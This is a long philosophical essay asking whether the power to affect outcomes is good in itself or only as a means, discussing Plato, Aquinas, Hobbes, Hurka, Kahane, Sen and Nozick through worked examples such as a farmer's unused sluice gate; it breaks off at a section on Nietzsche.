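# Is the power to affect outcomes good in itself or only as a means?

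## What does it mean to say that power is good in itself?

Power is an agent's capacity to affect outcomes, whether or not the agent ever uses it. A minister who could close a port has power, and so does a nurse who can set a dislocated shoulder. When the capacity is partial or shared by several people, it is usually called influence. Almost everyone agrees that power is useful, but philosophers disagree about whether it is also good in itself, meaning that having more of it makes a life or a world better apart from everything it brings about.

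The American philosopher William Frankena included "power and experiences of achievement" in his 1973 list of things good in themselves, alongside life, knowledge, love, beauty and freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes the list as one of the most comprehensive that anyone has suggested. Hedonists would reject power and nearly everything else on it, because they think only pleasure is good in itself. *Intrinsic values*, a University of Hong Kong tutorial, includes an exercise in which students decide whether things such as power, friendship, wealth and fame are valuable as a means, in themselves, both or neither. Power is harder to classify than most of the others, partly because the word can mean several different things.

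### Capacity, exercise and outcome

A surgeon's power to remove an appendix is a capacity, which she has even while asleep. It is distinct from its exercise, which is the operation, and from the outcome, which is the patient's recovery. She may keep the capacity and never operate again, or she may operate and lose the patient. The patient may also recover on antibiotics, without surgery. Someone who admires the surgeon's power may really be admiring her skilled work or her patients' recovery, and would then have no reason to value a capacity she never uses.

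The political theorist Steven Lukes changed his view of power. In 1974, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), he argued against treating power as a capacity to do things, because that would hide the conflict between those who hold power and those subject to it. By 2005 he described power as "a potentiality, not an actuality", which may never become actual.

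Capacities also differ from the resources that supply them. The philosopher Peter Morriss called the mistake of reducing power to resources the "vehicle fallacy". Dowding partly defends the practice in *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008), arguing that it is not a mistake if one measures resources relative to what others have, since what a person can do with money depends on how much everyone else has. On either view, banknotes confer no power in a country where nobody accepts them.

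Much writing on politics uses "power" more narrowly. The sociologist Max Weber defined it as the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. For the political scientist Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Thomas Hobbes had defined power more broadly, as a person's present means of obtaining some future good. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, describes two rival conceptions, one that reduces all social power to power over others and one that takes power to effect outcomes as the core notion. Abizadeh's own proposal, as Kolodny (2023) restates it in *Partners and Patients*, is that an agent's social power is a capacity to effect outcomes of some type with the assistance of certain agents and despite others. Some theorists, including Hanna Pitkin, think that "power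 to" and "power over" are different concepts and that no single account should cover both.

The question here concerns power in the wider sense, the ability to affect outcomes. Power over others, the capacity to determine what other people do or undergo, is a special case that needs separate treatment because it always involves a second person. A nurse who learns to set a shoulder takes nothing from anybody, whereas a landlord's power to evict at will makes the tenant less secure. Even if the landlord's power over the tenant is not good in itself, it doesn't follow that the nurse's skill isn't.

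### Means, ends and parts

Something has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good because of what it brings about or makes likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on value illustrates intrinsic value with a chain of questions. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. If we keep asking why each thing is good, we must eventually reach something that just is good, and that thing has intrinsic value.

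Instrumental value, the value a thing has as a means, adds nothing to the total value of the world. If the same ends came about without the means, the world would be no worse. So if power is only a means, a world that reached exactly the same outcomes by luck, with nobody able to affect anything, would be just as good. A thing can be good both as a means and in itself, so evidence that power is useful does not count against its being good in itself.

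Something may be good *for* a person without being good simply. The encyclopedia's example is a healthy villain, whose health is in his interest, though one may deny that it is a good thing or even hold that it is a bad one. Someone can likewise give different answers, without contradiction, to whether a tyrant's power is good for him and whether it is good simply. Things can also be good in ways other than as a means or an end. A medical result showing good health is good as a sign of health, though it doesn't cause it. Lending a house to a struggling artist may be good because of the opportunity it gives him, even if he squanders it. The common feeling that an unused power was "still a good thing to have" therefore doesn't show that the power was good for its own sake.

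Something can also have constitutive value, which is the value of being part of something good. The viola line in a string quartet, for example, is part of the performance rather than a means to it. People who say that power belongs to a good life often mean that it has this kind of value. To achieve something, rather than have it happen to them, a person must have been able to bring it about, and that ability can be seen as part of the achievement. Others would call the ability only a precondition, as oxygen is for the quartet's performance. *The importance of liberty is not in its value* argues that freedom makes valuable actions possible without adding any value of its own.

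### Two distinctions in goodness

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers used the word "intrinsic" for two ideas without distinguishing them, a confusion that would settle whether power is good in itself without any argument about power. G. E. Moore, who did most to make the notion precise, proposed asking whether a thing would be good if it existed "in absolute isolation", with nothing else in the universe. Such a thing would keep only its internal properties, and Moore later held that its intrinsic value depends on those properties alone.

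Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, separates two contrasts. The first is between value that a thing has in itself and value that it gets from another source. The second is between ends, which people value for their own sake, and means, which they value for the sake of something else. A thing can be good for its own sake and still get its value from another source. Korsgaard's example is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which is good for its own sake because of the part it plays in people's lives. Shelly Kagan has suggested another example, the pen with which Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen has the same internal properties as any other pen of its make. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* (1999) makes the general claim that some things are valuable for their own sake without being valuable in virtue of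 their internal properties.

Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts most of this but corrects one point. Korsgaard had treated the distinction between ends and means as one between ways people value things, but a thing can also *have* instrumental value without anyone valuing it, as penicillin did for millennia. Conversely, a miser values money for its own sake although it is good only as a means. Likewise, the fact that people crave power for its own sake would not show that they are right to.

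Power could hardly pass Moore's test. Ada's control of a sluice gate depends on a river, a field and a channel between them, and without these she has no such power to evaluate. If "intrinsic" meant "in virtue of internal properties alone", the definition would settle that power has no intrinsic value. Below, "intrinsic value" therefore means value for its own sake, whatever that value depends on. Kahane uses the term the same way in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, and the encyclopedia defends this usage on grounds of tradition.

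Not everyone accepts that the ideas can be separated. W. D. Ross, an Oxford contemporary of Moore's, held that only facts have intrinsic value. On his view the pan itself is not good for its own sake, though the fact that it plays a certain role may be. This makes less difference for power than one might expect, because we would then assess the fact *that Ada controls the gate*, which already includes the river and the field.

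Korsgaard's distinction also allows for another possibility. If a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things, then one of those relations might be being a means to them. She writes of luxurious instruments as valued for their own sakes on condition that they are useful. This possibility suits power unusually well, since power might be good in its own right because it is a means to so many ends, whether or not those ends are achieved. A related idea is the political philosopher Ian Carter's non-specific value of liberty, which Garnett describes as its value "simply *qua* liberty" and not as liberty to do some particular thing.

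### The sluice gate

A workable test for power must differ from Moore's. Thomas Hurka, in *Value Theory* (2014), describes a less strict account, on which a thing's intrinsic goodness is the share of the world's overall goodness located in it or attributable to it. That suggests comparing two situations that have the same outcomes and differ only in the power to affect them, and asking whether the situations differ in value.

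Ada and Ben farm neighbouring fields. Both fields get the same rain at the right times all season, and each produces 100 tonnes of wheat. Ada's field has a sluice gate that can let in river water, and Ben's doesn't. Ada never needs to move the gate and never does. Have things gone better for Ada than for Ben in any way?

Someone could answer yes for reasons other than the value of Ada's own power. Ada may sleep better because she has the gate, but better sleep is an outcome. To remove this difference, we can suppose that Ben also has a gate, which has rusted solid without his noticing, so that he sleeps as well as she does. Ada's gate may also give her power over a third farmer downstream, which would change that farmer's capacities as well as hers. We can rule this out by supposing that the river has enough water for everyone.

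The most tempting wrong reason is that it might not have rained. To see what that is worth one needs the notion of expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that at sowing time the chance of a wet year is 90 per cent and the chance of a drought 10 per cent, and that a drought cuts an unwatered crop to 20 tonnes. Counting every tonne as equally valuable, Ben's expected harvest is

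0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92 tonnes.

Ada can open her gate in a drought and save the crop, so her harvest is 100 tonnes. Before anyone knows the weather, the gate is worth 8 tonnes a year to her, even though it stays shut nine years out of ten. This is a kind of instrumental value called option value, the extra value of keeping later choices open when one may learn something before making them. An unused power can therefore be worth having without being good in itself. To isolate any value the power has in itself, the comparison must assume that rain is certain, so that the gate protects against nothing.

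But then the only thing Ada can do with the gate is drown a healthy crop, and anyone who finds the gate worthless may be reacting to that. Suppose, finally, that she could use the river water to grow rice, with the same profit and effort as wheat. Ada could have grown rice, but she preferred wheat and got the same result as Ben.

If Ben's season still seems to lack something, the missing value could be intrinsic or constitutive. Moore's principle of organic unities is that a whole may be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, and a good harvest under Ada's control might be such a whole. To help tell the two kinds of value apart, we can suppose that locusts destroy both crops. A capacity that is good in itself should still have some value in that case, but one that matters only as part of successful farming should not.

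### Four verdicts and their price

Suppose the climate is uncertain again, and Ada does not yet own the gate and would have to give up 10 tonnes a year to have it.

If power is only a means, she should refuse, since she would pay 10 for a gain of 8. She should pay even less if she is liable to open it by mistake, and a careless enough farmer should refuse it even as a gift. On this view, it also doesn't matter who holds a power, provided the results are the same.

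If power is good in itself, she has reason to buy as long as having control is worth more to her than 2 tonnes of wheat. This assumes that the two can be measured on one scale, which some philosophers would deny. She would have some reason to pay even in a country without droughts. She would also lose something of value by handing the gate to a better farmer, though perhaps the loss would be worth bearing.

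Someone may think instead that power is good only when used. The extra value then occurs in only one year out of ten, so it must be worth more than 20 tonnes in that year to make up for the missing 2 tonnes a year. But it isn't clear that Ada uses her power only in that year, because leaving the gate shut can also be a way of using it. If she studies the sky each morning and decides not to open the gate, she is exercising control in a way she wouldn't be if she had forgotten about it.

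The remaining view is that power is good only when used well. As Langton explains, Kant held a view with the same structure about happiness, which he thought valuable only when accompanied by a good will. If only half of Ada's uses of the power would be creditable, and the crop would be saved either way, the figure rises from 20 tonnes to 40. On this view, a person deciding whether to seek power has to estimate her own future conduct as well as the weather. If misused power is bad rather than just worthless, and she expects to misuse it often enough, she has a reason to turn it down however little she would have to give up for it.

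## Why do many philosophers hold that power is only a means?

According to Brink (2010), most people think of power as they think of money. They consider it good when it lets them do worthwhile things, bad when it lets them do foolish or wrong ones, and not good in itself. Gentzler (2005) supports this view with an example. Suppose you could make anybody do anything you wanted, but couldn't think of anything worthwhile for them to do. Your power would then seem worthless to you. Gentzler models the case on Aristotle's argument about honour, which people do not value when it comes from admirers they don't respect, for qualities they don't care about.

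### The tyrant who does not do what he wants

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Polus, an admirer of the orator Gorgias, praises orators because they can kill, rob or banish anyone they please, as tyrants can. Socrates replies that if power is good for whoever has it, orators and tyrants have the least power of anyone in the city, because they do almost nothing they want, even though they do what they think best.

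Socrates argues that a patient who swallows a painful medicine wants only the health it should bring, and a merchant who risks a sea voyage wants only the wealth. Killing, banishing and confiscating are likewise neither good nor bad in themselves, and people do them because they expect some good to follow. A tyrant who banishes a rival in the false belief that he will gain by it has done what he thought best, but he has not got what he wanted. Polus has already agreed that power is good for its holder, so he has to admit that this tyrant lacks power.

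Brown and Shaw (2024), in *Socrates and Coherent Desire*, set out Polus's difficulty as four claims that cannot all be true:

- Power is the ability to do what one wants.
- Doing what one wants is the same as doing what one thinks best.
- Doing what one thinks best without intelligence is bad for the person who does it.
- Power is good for the person who has it.

Socrates denies that doing what one wants is the same as doing what one thinks best. One could instead deny that power is good for its holder, and say that a foolish tyrant has great power and that it harms him. This description is more natural if power is the capacity to affect outcomes, since the tyrant plainly has that capacity.

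Many readers also suspect a fallacy. The patient and the merchant want things that *they* regard as good, but the conclusion holds only if people want what is really good for them. In the usual sense of "want", a merchant whose wealth ruins him did get what he wanted. Wolfsdorf (2008), in *Gorgias 466a4–468e5*, describes a reply by Terry Penner, who thinks people often do want what is really good. Parents want what is best for their children, and only an obtuse parent would assume that this is the same as what the parent thinks best. Brown and Shaw defend Socrates differently. On their reading, a person wants what would seem best to him if he made his existing beliefs and desires consistent. Socrates is confident that this would always include acting justly, because everyone he has questioned so far has turned out to be committed to it. Brown and Shaw accept that further questioning could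 undermine his confidence.

Scholars disagree about whether Socrates himself believes that everyone desires the good. Wolfsdorf thinks he borrows this premise from common opinion because it lets him reach his conclusion more quickly than another argument he could use. *Power, Getting What You Want, and Happiness* defends the argument as valid when "power" and "want" have their ordinary senses.

Even if the argument is sound, it does not establish that power is only a means. Brown and Shaw distinguish the ability to do what seems best from the ability to achieve what is unconditionally good. The ability to achieve what is unconditionally good is always good for its holder, but only because its definition includes a good result. The ability to do what seems best can harm its holder, but something can be good in itself and still do more harm than good. If having power in itself benefited a tyrant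 by 5 and his misuse of it harmed him by 50, he would be better off without it, although it had some value of its own. Socrates's rule about medicine and voyages covers only what people do for the sake of something else, so applying it to power assumes the point in dispute, which is whether people should want power only for the sake of something else.

Socrates comes closest to addressing that point when he imagines hiding a dagger under his arm in a crowded market. He tells Polus that he now has a tyrant's power, since anyone he thinks should die will die at once. Polus denies that this is great power, because the city would certainly punish the killer. Polus, who began by admiring power, is now judging it by whether it benefits the person who has it.

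Polus then turns to a killer who escaped punishment. He says Archelaus took the throne of Macedonia by murdering his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old brother. Polus thinks Archelaus is happy, and Socrates thinks he is wretched if he is unjust. By now they are arguing about injustice, and neither asks whether Archelaus's power would have been worth anything to him apart from what he did with it and what he got by it.

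### Aquinas and Hobbes

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argues that happiness does not consist in power in an article of his *Summa Theologiae*, *Whether man's happiness consists in power?* He uses "happiness" to mean a person's complete good, not just a pleasant feeling. Happiness in this sense is the last end, for whose sake people do everything else, but power is a "principle", a starting point from which actions come. Power can also be used for good or evil, so it cannot be the same as happiness, which is wholly good. Aquinas allows that some happiness might consist in using power well, but he credits that to virtue.

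He adds four reasons that apply equally to power, wealth, honour and fame. Bad people can have them, people who have them can still lack wisdom or health, having them can be harmful, and they come mostly from fortune rather than from within. These reasons show that power is not the supreme good. But health would fail most of the same tests, since wicked people can be healthy and healthy people can lack wisdom. That doesn't settle whether health is good in itself. Someone who thinks power has intrinsic value needs only to hold that it is one good among several.

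Aquinas's remark about starting points is harder to answer. A capacity is always a capacity *for* something, so it seems odd to treat the capacity itself as what is worth having. Still, a starting point can also be an end. Knowing Greek makes it possible to read Homer, and someone might reasonably value the knowledge for its own sake too. To rule this out for power, Aquinas would need the further premise that a starting point's only value comes from what it leads to.

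Aquinas also considers an opposing argument, that people should desire power most because they shun its opposite, servitude, more than anything else. He replies that they shun servitude because it hinders the good use of power. This explanation fits less well when a servant resents having a master even though the master lets him do everything he would have done anyway.

Hobbes defined power as "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good" in the chapter *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour and Worthiness* of *Leviathan* (1651). The word "apparent" separates him from Socrates, because a tyrant who can get what merely looks good to him has power in Hobbes's sense, even if getting it ruins him.

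The definition leaves open whether power is also good in itself, just as defining money as a means of exchange leaves open whether someone could have reason to value a coin for its own sake. Hobbes's account better explains why people might *seem* to want power for its own sake. He distinguishes natural powers, such as strength, prudence and eloquence, from instrumental ones, such as riches, reputation and friends, which people acquire through their natural powers or by fortune and then use to acquire more. He therefore writes that power, like fame, grows as it proceeds, just as heavy bodies move faster the further they go. So a person who expects to want many things later, but doesn't yet know which, has good reason to keep gathering influence with no particular use in mind. To others, he would look just like someone who loved power for itself. He might even come to love it that way, since,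 as John Stuart Mill observed, people can come to desire as an end what they first sought as a means.

### Is it better to be powerful or lucky?

In 1980 the political theorist Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definitions. Your luck is how likely you are to get your way if you do nothing, and your decisiveness is how much likelier you become to get it by making an effort. Barry calls the total success:

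success = luck + decisiveness.

Barry holds that a person has more power the more opposition they could overcome, whether or not they ever meet any.

Suppose a committee of five decides by majority vote, with a coin toss to break ties. If the other four split evenly, a member who stays at home has a 50 per cent chance of getting her way, so her luck is 0.5. Voting raises that chance to 100 per cent, so her decisiveness is also 0.5. If all four agree with her, her luck is 1 and her decisiveness is 0. If all four oppose her, both are 0. Her power is the same in all three cases, because she always has one vote in five. A chair who could overrule the other four would have far more power, with a decisiveness of 1 even when everyone opposed her.

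If the committee always agrees with the ordinary member, she gets her way every time, and the chair could do no better. It is then hard to see what she misses by having less power than the chair.

One thing she has missed is security, because luck lasts only as long as other people's preferences do. Lukes and Haglund mention the Taliban, whose luck ended when their interests were no longer consistent enough with those of the United States. Barry therefore thought that power matters more to people the less certain they are about who will side with whom. But this is the same option value that Ada's sluice gate had when the weather was uncertain. It makes power valuable as a means, and it disappears once the committee's agreement is guaranteed. On Barry's account, guaranteed luck is then as good as power, and better if using power takes any effort.

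Real cases of luck without power are harder to find than the committee example suggests. Keith Dowding extended Barry's idea to what he calls systematic luck, which people have when the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. His example is capitalists in a democracy, who benefit because elections and short time horizons keep governments from moving to socialism. Lukes and Haglund object that governments hold back partly because their electoral prospects depend on what capitalists do. If so, capitalists' power is the reason they don't need to act, and their comfortable position is no evidence that luck alone would serve them as well.

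Measuring luck by whether people get what they want is also problematic, because powerful people can influence what others want. Lukes and Haglund cite Thomas Frank's account of Kansas, in which Republicans often presented repealing the estate tax as help for small farmers, although the very rich gained by far the most. A farmer who was persuaded to want the repeal, and got it without trying, was lucky in Barry's sense but perhaps no better off.

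A fair comparison would therefore need two people placed as Ada and Ben were, with equal and secure results but unequal power. Barry's definitions do not determine which of the two is better off. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter will say that neither is. Thomas Hurka, who counts agency itself among human goods, would say that the lucky person, who has less power, has missed something good.

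### Turning the orbits of lifeless planets

The recent debate about cosmic significance isolates the question of power more clearly. Many people feel that humanity is too small to matter in such a large universe. Kahane argued in earlier work that size is irrelevant and that our significance depends on what else of value exists. On this view, we matter immensely if we are alone but hardly at all if there is intelligent life all over the universe.

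Hughes (2017), in *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, doubts that this explains the feeling. Pascal and John Updike both described it, and they wrote about the size and age of the universe but never mentioned other civilisations. Hughes himself feels, if anything, worse when he imagines a barren universe. He suggests that people feel the lack of causal power. A thing can be causally significant when nothing of value is at stake, as when a body of warm, moist air turns a storm into a hurricane that strikes uninhabited land. Hughes thinks we would probably feel "rather pleased with ourselves" if we could steer distant stars and make the universe serve our purposes.

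Hughes doesn't think this craving is justified. He writes that people treat power as though it were intrinsically valuable, a tendency seen at its most grotesque in the history of totalitarian politics. In his view, power is only a means, like cash, and the things people care about most, such as relationships, art and social justice, hardly depend on control over distant galaxies. The comparison with cash illustrates his view, but he gives no separate argument that power is like cash in this respect.

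Kahane replies that steering the stars is a poor test, because people who could control the universe would presumably do something valuable with that power, such as settling other planets or making art on an astronomical scale. To test causal reach alone, he imagines a device that can change the orbits of planets in faraway galaxies. Those planets have no life and never could have any, so no arrangement of them is better than any other. The device's owners might feel mighty at first. But everything that mattered to them on Earth would be just as significant or insignificant as before, and they would have no reason to move a planet one way rather than another. Kahane argues that if it is pointless for Sisyphus to roll one rock up a hill, it is just as pointless to roll billions of them across the universe.

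He also denies that people crave power of this kind. Most people who worry about their cosmic insignificance are not power-hungry, and those who are power-hungry want to control other people or have high status rather than move rocks.

Kahane holds that a thing's importance within a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the overall intrinsic value there, compared with other things in that domain. A slip of the tongue that loses a client may be important in a career but trivial in the history of a country. Ben Jonson would have been more important in English culture if Shakespeare had died young, even if Jonson's own influence had been the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that life on Earth has a value of 5. If nothing else in the universe has value, Earth accounts for all of it. If a thousand other planets each have a value of 5, Earth accounts for about a tenth of one per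 cent. Earth is less important in the second case, although its size and causal reach are the same. The Blog of the APA's *Is it hubris to think we matter* (2023) argues similarly that gigantic cosmic explosions have no significance where there is no conscious life, because conscious life is what makes anything matter.

Kahane reads David Benatar and Robert Nozick as holding that importance requires both value and causal reach. Benatar argues that earthly life has no significance beyond our planet because nothing we do on Earth has any effect beyond it. Their view fits the usual examples of important people, such as Napoleon and Mandela, who affected millions of people. Kahane answers that wide reach matters only because there is usually more of value within it. The mayor of New York City, for example, is more important than the governor of Alaska, although Alaska is much larger.

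Kahane adds that Benatar confuses the universe as a whole with the *rest* of the universe. A part can make a great difference to the value of a whole without affecting the other parts. A short period of agony at the end of a pleasant life makes the whole life worse without affecting the earlier years. Kahane's literary example is less convincing. He thinks that if Max Brod had destroyed Kafka's manuscripts, as Kafka asked, Kafka would still have been an extraordinarily important literary figure, although no one would have known it. Someone who sides with Nozick could say that the lost books would have been very good but not important.

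### Power over things that matter

Kahane's device makes it hard to believe that causal reach is worth having regardless of what it reaches. It is less clearly evidence against the value of power over things that matter, because the lifeless planets contain nothing good to bring about and nothing whose fate is worth controlling. Gentzler's example has the same limitation, since it includes nothing worthwhile to make anyone do. Someone may hold that power is good for its own sake only when it is power over something that matters, much as Korsgaard's enamelled frying pan is good for its own sake only because of its part in people's lives. They would also expect the device to be worthless. Kahane concludes only that the importance people seek has "at least a potential link to value", which even an unused power can have.

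Both views rank the mayor above the governor, because the mayor makes more difference to what matters and also has more power over it, so this example does not settle the question either. Kahane's account of importance is also neutral. It measures importance by intrinsic value, so to apply it we must already know whether power has intrinsic value.

A better test would use inhabited planets. Suppose the people of one planet can choose between an orbit with longer summers and one with longer winters. Both are safe, they would live equally well in either, and they choose the longer summers. The people of a second planet have the same climate and live equally good lives, but they cannot change their orbit. The device gives nobody power over another planet's people. If power is only a means, the two peoples are equally well off. But someone could think that the people who chose their climate have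 something more and still agree with everything Kahane says about the lifeless planets.

Those who think power is only a means could answer that this reaction is a habit. Power over something as important as a climate is nearly always useful, so it may still seem valuable in an artificial case where it is useless. Kahane describes a similar illusion in the owners of his device, who feel mighty until they reflect for a moment. The thought that people who chose their climate have something more would also have to persist after such reflection.

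## What are the best arguments that power is good in itself?

If the people who chose their climate have something more, someone should be able to say what it is. Frankena's list, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces it, gives no reason for including power. It also pairs power with "experiences of achievement", which is odd because a vivid dream could supply the experiences without the power.

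Any argument for power's intrinsic value faces two difficulties. If that value lies only in what people do with power, Ada's power has none, because her gate stays shut all season. And if it lies in affecting the world, tyrants' success seems to count in their favour, because they have affected the world more than most people.

### Saying no nine times

The Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka gave the most direct argument in "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987) and returned to it in *Perfectionism* (1993). According to Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Hurka treats agency as an ideal, which consists in making a causal impact on the world and determining facts about it. The argument can be set out like this:

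- It is good in itself to determine more facts about the world.
- Someone who picks one option out of ten determines more facts than someone who has only that option.
- So it is good in itself to have the ten options, even for a person who would end up with the same one anyway.

Suppose a doctor has ten job offers and takes the one in Leeds, and the army posts another doctor to the same hospital to do the same work. The first doctor also made it true that she isn't in Cardiff or Lyon, whereas the army decided that for the second. Hurka writes that to have ten options is "to be able to say no nine times", and to be responsible for those refusals.

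This helps with Ada's gate, because refusing to open it also determines what happens. If Ada looks at the river each morning and leaves the gate shut, her field stays dry because of her decision. Ben's field also stays dry, but not because of anything he decides.

Hurka's argument is weaker if Ada has forgotten that the gate exists. She is still able to say no, as she is when asleep, but it is hard to see what she has said no to. People can be responsible for things they never considered, as a lifeguard is if she forgets to look at the water and a swimmer drowns. But such forgetting is a failure of agency, and hardly part of an ideal of it. So Hurka's argument supports the value of having options that a person at least notices, but only weakly supports the value of a power that nobody thinks about.

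Counting refusals also seems to overvalue trivial choices. A shopper who turns down thirty-nine brands of toothpaste has determined more facts than one who turns down two. Hurka accepts that some gains in autonomy are not worth seeking, and he considers the objection that options matter only when they concern goals that structure days or years of a life. Gustafsson goes further and denies that options no rational person would choose add any intrinsic value. Hurka needs a way to tell important exercises of agency from trivial ones, and his theory of achievement provides one.

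### Goals that reach further

Hurka (2024) defined an achievement as the successful pursuit of a goal in which the person's competence helps explain the success. Hurka, an amateur golfer, occasionally hits the ball near the hole, but this isn't an achievement because his skill doesn't explain it. By the same standard, a hiker who accidentally starts an avalanche greatly affects the valley but hasn't achieved anything.

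On this theory, achievements are better when their goals cover more times, places and objects, and perhaps especially more people. One of Hurka's reasons is that pursuing a distant or extended goal exercises rational powers that other animals lack, since they can intentionally affect only their immediate surroundings. The other is that if achieving something means making the world match one's mind, a person does more of this when the goal includes more of the world. He suggests this may explain why Aristotle and other classical philosophers took political life as the model of an active life, since political leaders pursue goals that involve many people.

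The other measure is how many smaller goals a person achieves as means to a larger one. Hurka illustrates it with a deliberately simple model. Each achieved goal is worth 1 unit, plus 1 for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected goals are worth 7. If six of them are means to the seventh, the total rises to 13:

6 × 1 + 7 = 13.

If four small goals serve two middle ones, two each, and the middle ones serve a single aim at the top, the total is

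4 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 7 = 17.

When someone pursues the top goal incompetently and fails, the lower goals still contribute their 10 units. If the pursuit is competent but fails through bad luck, the top goal earns half credit, or 3.5 units, for a total of 13.5.

On this argument, competent success is good in itself, and it is better the more goals it includes and organises. Only powerful people can achieve the most extensive kinds. But this makes power valuable only as a requirement for achievement, or at most as part of it. Someone who could have achieved all seven goals but pursued none of them would have nothing of value on this account.

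Great power can even make achievements worse by making them less complex. Hurka points out that a member of parliament can shape a whole society for decades by casting a vote, whereas standing on a particular mountain on a particular day may require achieving many subordinate goals. An absolute ruler might need only a single order to abolish a cruel law, while a reformer with less power would need twenty years of meetings, petitions and court cases, which would make the reformer's success the more complex achievement.

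This problem is worse for Gwen Bradford's theory of achievement, the main rival to Hurka's. In *The Value of Achievements* (2012), Bradford argues that the value of what someone produces cannot account for all of an achievement's value. A cure for cancer is valuable, but finding it has further value because it was difficult. Bradford treats the will as a characteristic human capacity and holds that exercising it is good in itself. In the Prindle Institute's *Achievement Matters with Gwen Bradford* (2017), she describes effort as at least one source of an achievement's value. If so, anything achieved by someone powerful enough to do everything effortlessly would lack the value that comes from effort.

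Hurka's reply to Bradford suggests an answer. Bradford's view implies that a virtuoso violinist who can play a very difficult piece without effort would do better to take up something he is bad at, but Hurka thinks the violinist's performance is obviously a valuable achievement. Skill lets people do the same things more easily, but it also lets them do more complex things with the same effort, which is why serious musicians want more of it. The same could be true of power. A ruler who can get things done with a nod would gain from that power if he used the time it saved to attempt something harder.

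Hurka thinks that wider reach makes knowledge more valuable, but by diminishing amounts and only up to a limit. Otherwise, knowing a law of physics would be worth vastly more than knowing any particular fact, which he finds not credible. If achievement works the same way, governing a billion people is not a thousand times better for a ruler than governing a million.

### Fasting and starving

Neither of Hurka's arguments gives much credit to power that someone holds but doesn't use. A case from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen looks more promising. Two people are starving. One has no choice about it, and the other is fasting for religious reasons and could eat if she chose. As Gustafsson reports, Sen thinks the second person is better off overall. His argument has three steps:

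- The two people end up in the same condition, with nothing to eat.
- The one who is fasting is better off.
- The relevant difference is that she could have eaten, so being able to eat is worth something apart from eating.

One can dispute the first step. Fasting is different from merely starving, so the two may not end up with the same outcome, a possibility Sen noticed. Gustafsson replies that this difference still depends on her power to eat, since her hunger is a fast only because she could have ended it.

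However, the woman who fasts also has a purpose she believes in and the resolve to go hungry for it. Imagine a third person, just as devout, who keeps the same fast believing that her larder is full, when thieves emptied it on the first night. She goes hungry for the same reason and resists the same temptation, but she could not have eaten. Her larder is like Ben's rusted gate. It is much less obvious that she is worse off than the woman who has food, and if she isn't, the resolve is what mattered in Sen's case.

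People who think choice is valuable because it uses reason should probably accept that result. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* points out that exercising one's rational capacities is a mental activity that requires no real options, so even slaves can do it. An argument that real power is good in itself therefore has to appeal to something beyond good deliberation.

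Accounts of patient choice in medical ethics usually focus on the act of choosing, either because it gets patients what they want or because it exercises their autonomy. Walker (2020) argues that these accounts overlook circumstances in which having the option is what matters. A dialysis patient who never stops treatment might well value being free to stop at any time. But that freedom may also change how the nurses speak to her and how she feels on the way to the clinic, and we would have to exclude those effects before we could say that the option was good in itself.

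A similar problem affects a case about a horse in *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals* (Wilcox 2021). Florence lives on a nature reserve with a devoted ranger, who plans every minute of her day so that all the desires that matter to her well-being are satisfied. Wilcox thinks her life lacks something, because liberty consists in having opportunities to direct one's own life, and having them is good in itself even when it makes no difference to how an animal feels. But Florence lacks much more than opportunities. She never chooses or acts for herself, and Wilcox adds that she never forms the more specific desires she would have in the wild, such as to swim in one lake or to avoid a certain horse. A cleaner test would leave her gate unlocked and suppose that she never tries it. On Wilcox's view the unlocked gate would still make her life better, but whether it would is the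 same question that Ada's gate raised.

The examples of the fasting woman and Florence at least avoid the problem of the tyrant, because they concern power over the course of one's own life. Someone could value that power highly without thinking it good to control anyone else's life.

### Machines that act for us

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes an experience machine that can make its users feel they are writing a great novel or making a friend while they float in a tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life. If life in the tank lacks something even though it feels just as good, then the feeling of affecting outcomes can't replace actually affecting them.

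Someone might answer that this only shows what people *want*. On a desire theory, a person's good is getting what she desires, so the machine is bad for anyone who doesn't want it. But as Hurka notes in *Value Theory*, the theory also implies that the machine is best for someone who does want it. He and other perfectionists, who believe that certain human excellences are good whether or not anyone desires them, think that this person too would miss out on real knowledge, achievement and attachments.

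The tank case has a weakness as an argument that power is good in itself, because people in the tank also have mostly false beliefs and friends who do not exist. These facts alone might make their lives worse, even if being able to affect the world had no value.

Nozick imagined another device, the result machine, that separates these things better. It brings about in the real world whatever its user would have brought about. Suppose a woman wants her town to have a hospital. The machine builds the same hospital she would have built, and she knows that it did. The patients are real, and she has no false beliefs. Nozick found it disturbing that such machines would live our lives for us, and thought we may want to live them ourselves. If he was right, it matters that people bring things about, not only that those things happen.

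But the woman could have switched off the machine and built the hospital. She has this power throughout, and her life still seems to lack something because she doesn't use it. Her case therefore counts against the idea that holding power is enough. The article *Achievements, Luck and Value* gives a similar example, in which Archie succeeds because gusts of wind happen to cancel each other out. He may have plenty of ability, but his success isn't an achievement, because it isn't primarily creditable to that ability. In both examples, power that plays no part in what happens seems to contribute little.

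### Nietzsche and the love of resistance

In *The Antichrist*, Friedrich Nietzsche identifies the good as power itself, the will to power, and whatever heightens the feeling of power. Someone in Nozick's experience machine could have the feeling without the power, so the claims that power itself and the will to power are good need separate support.

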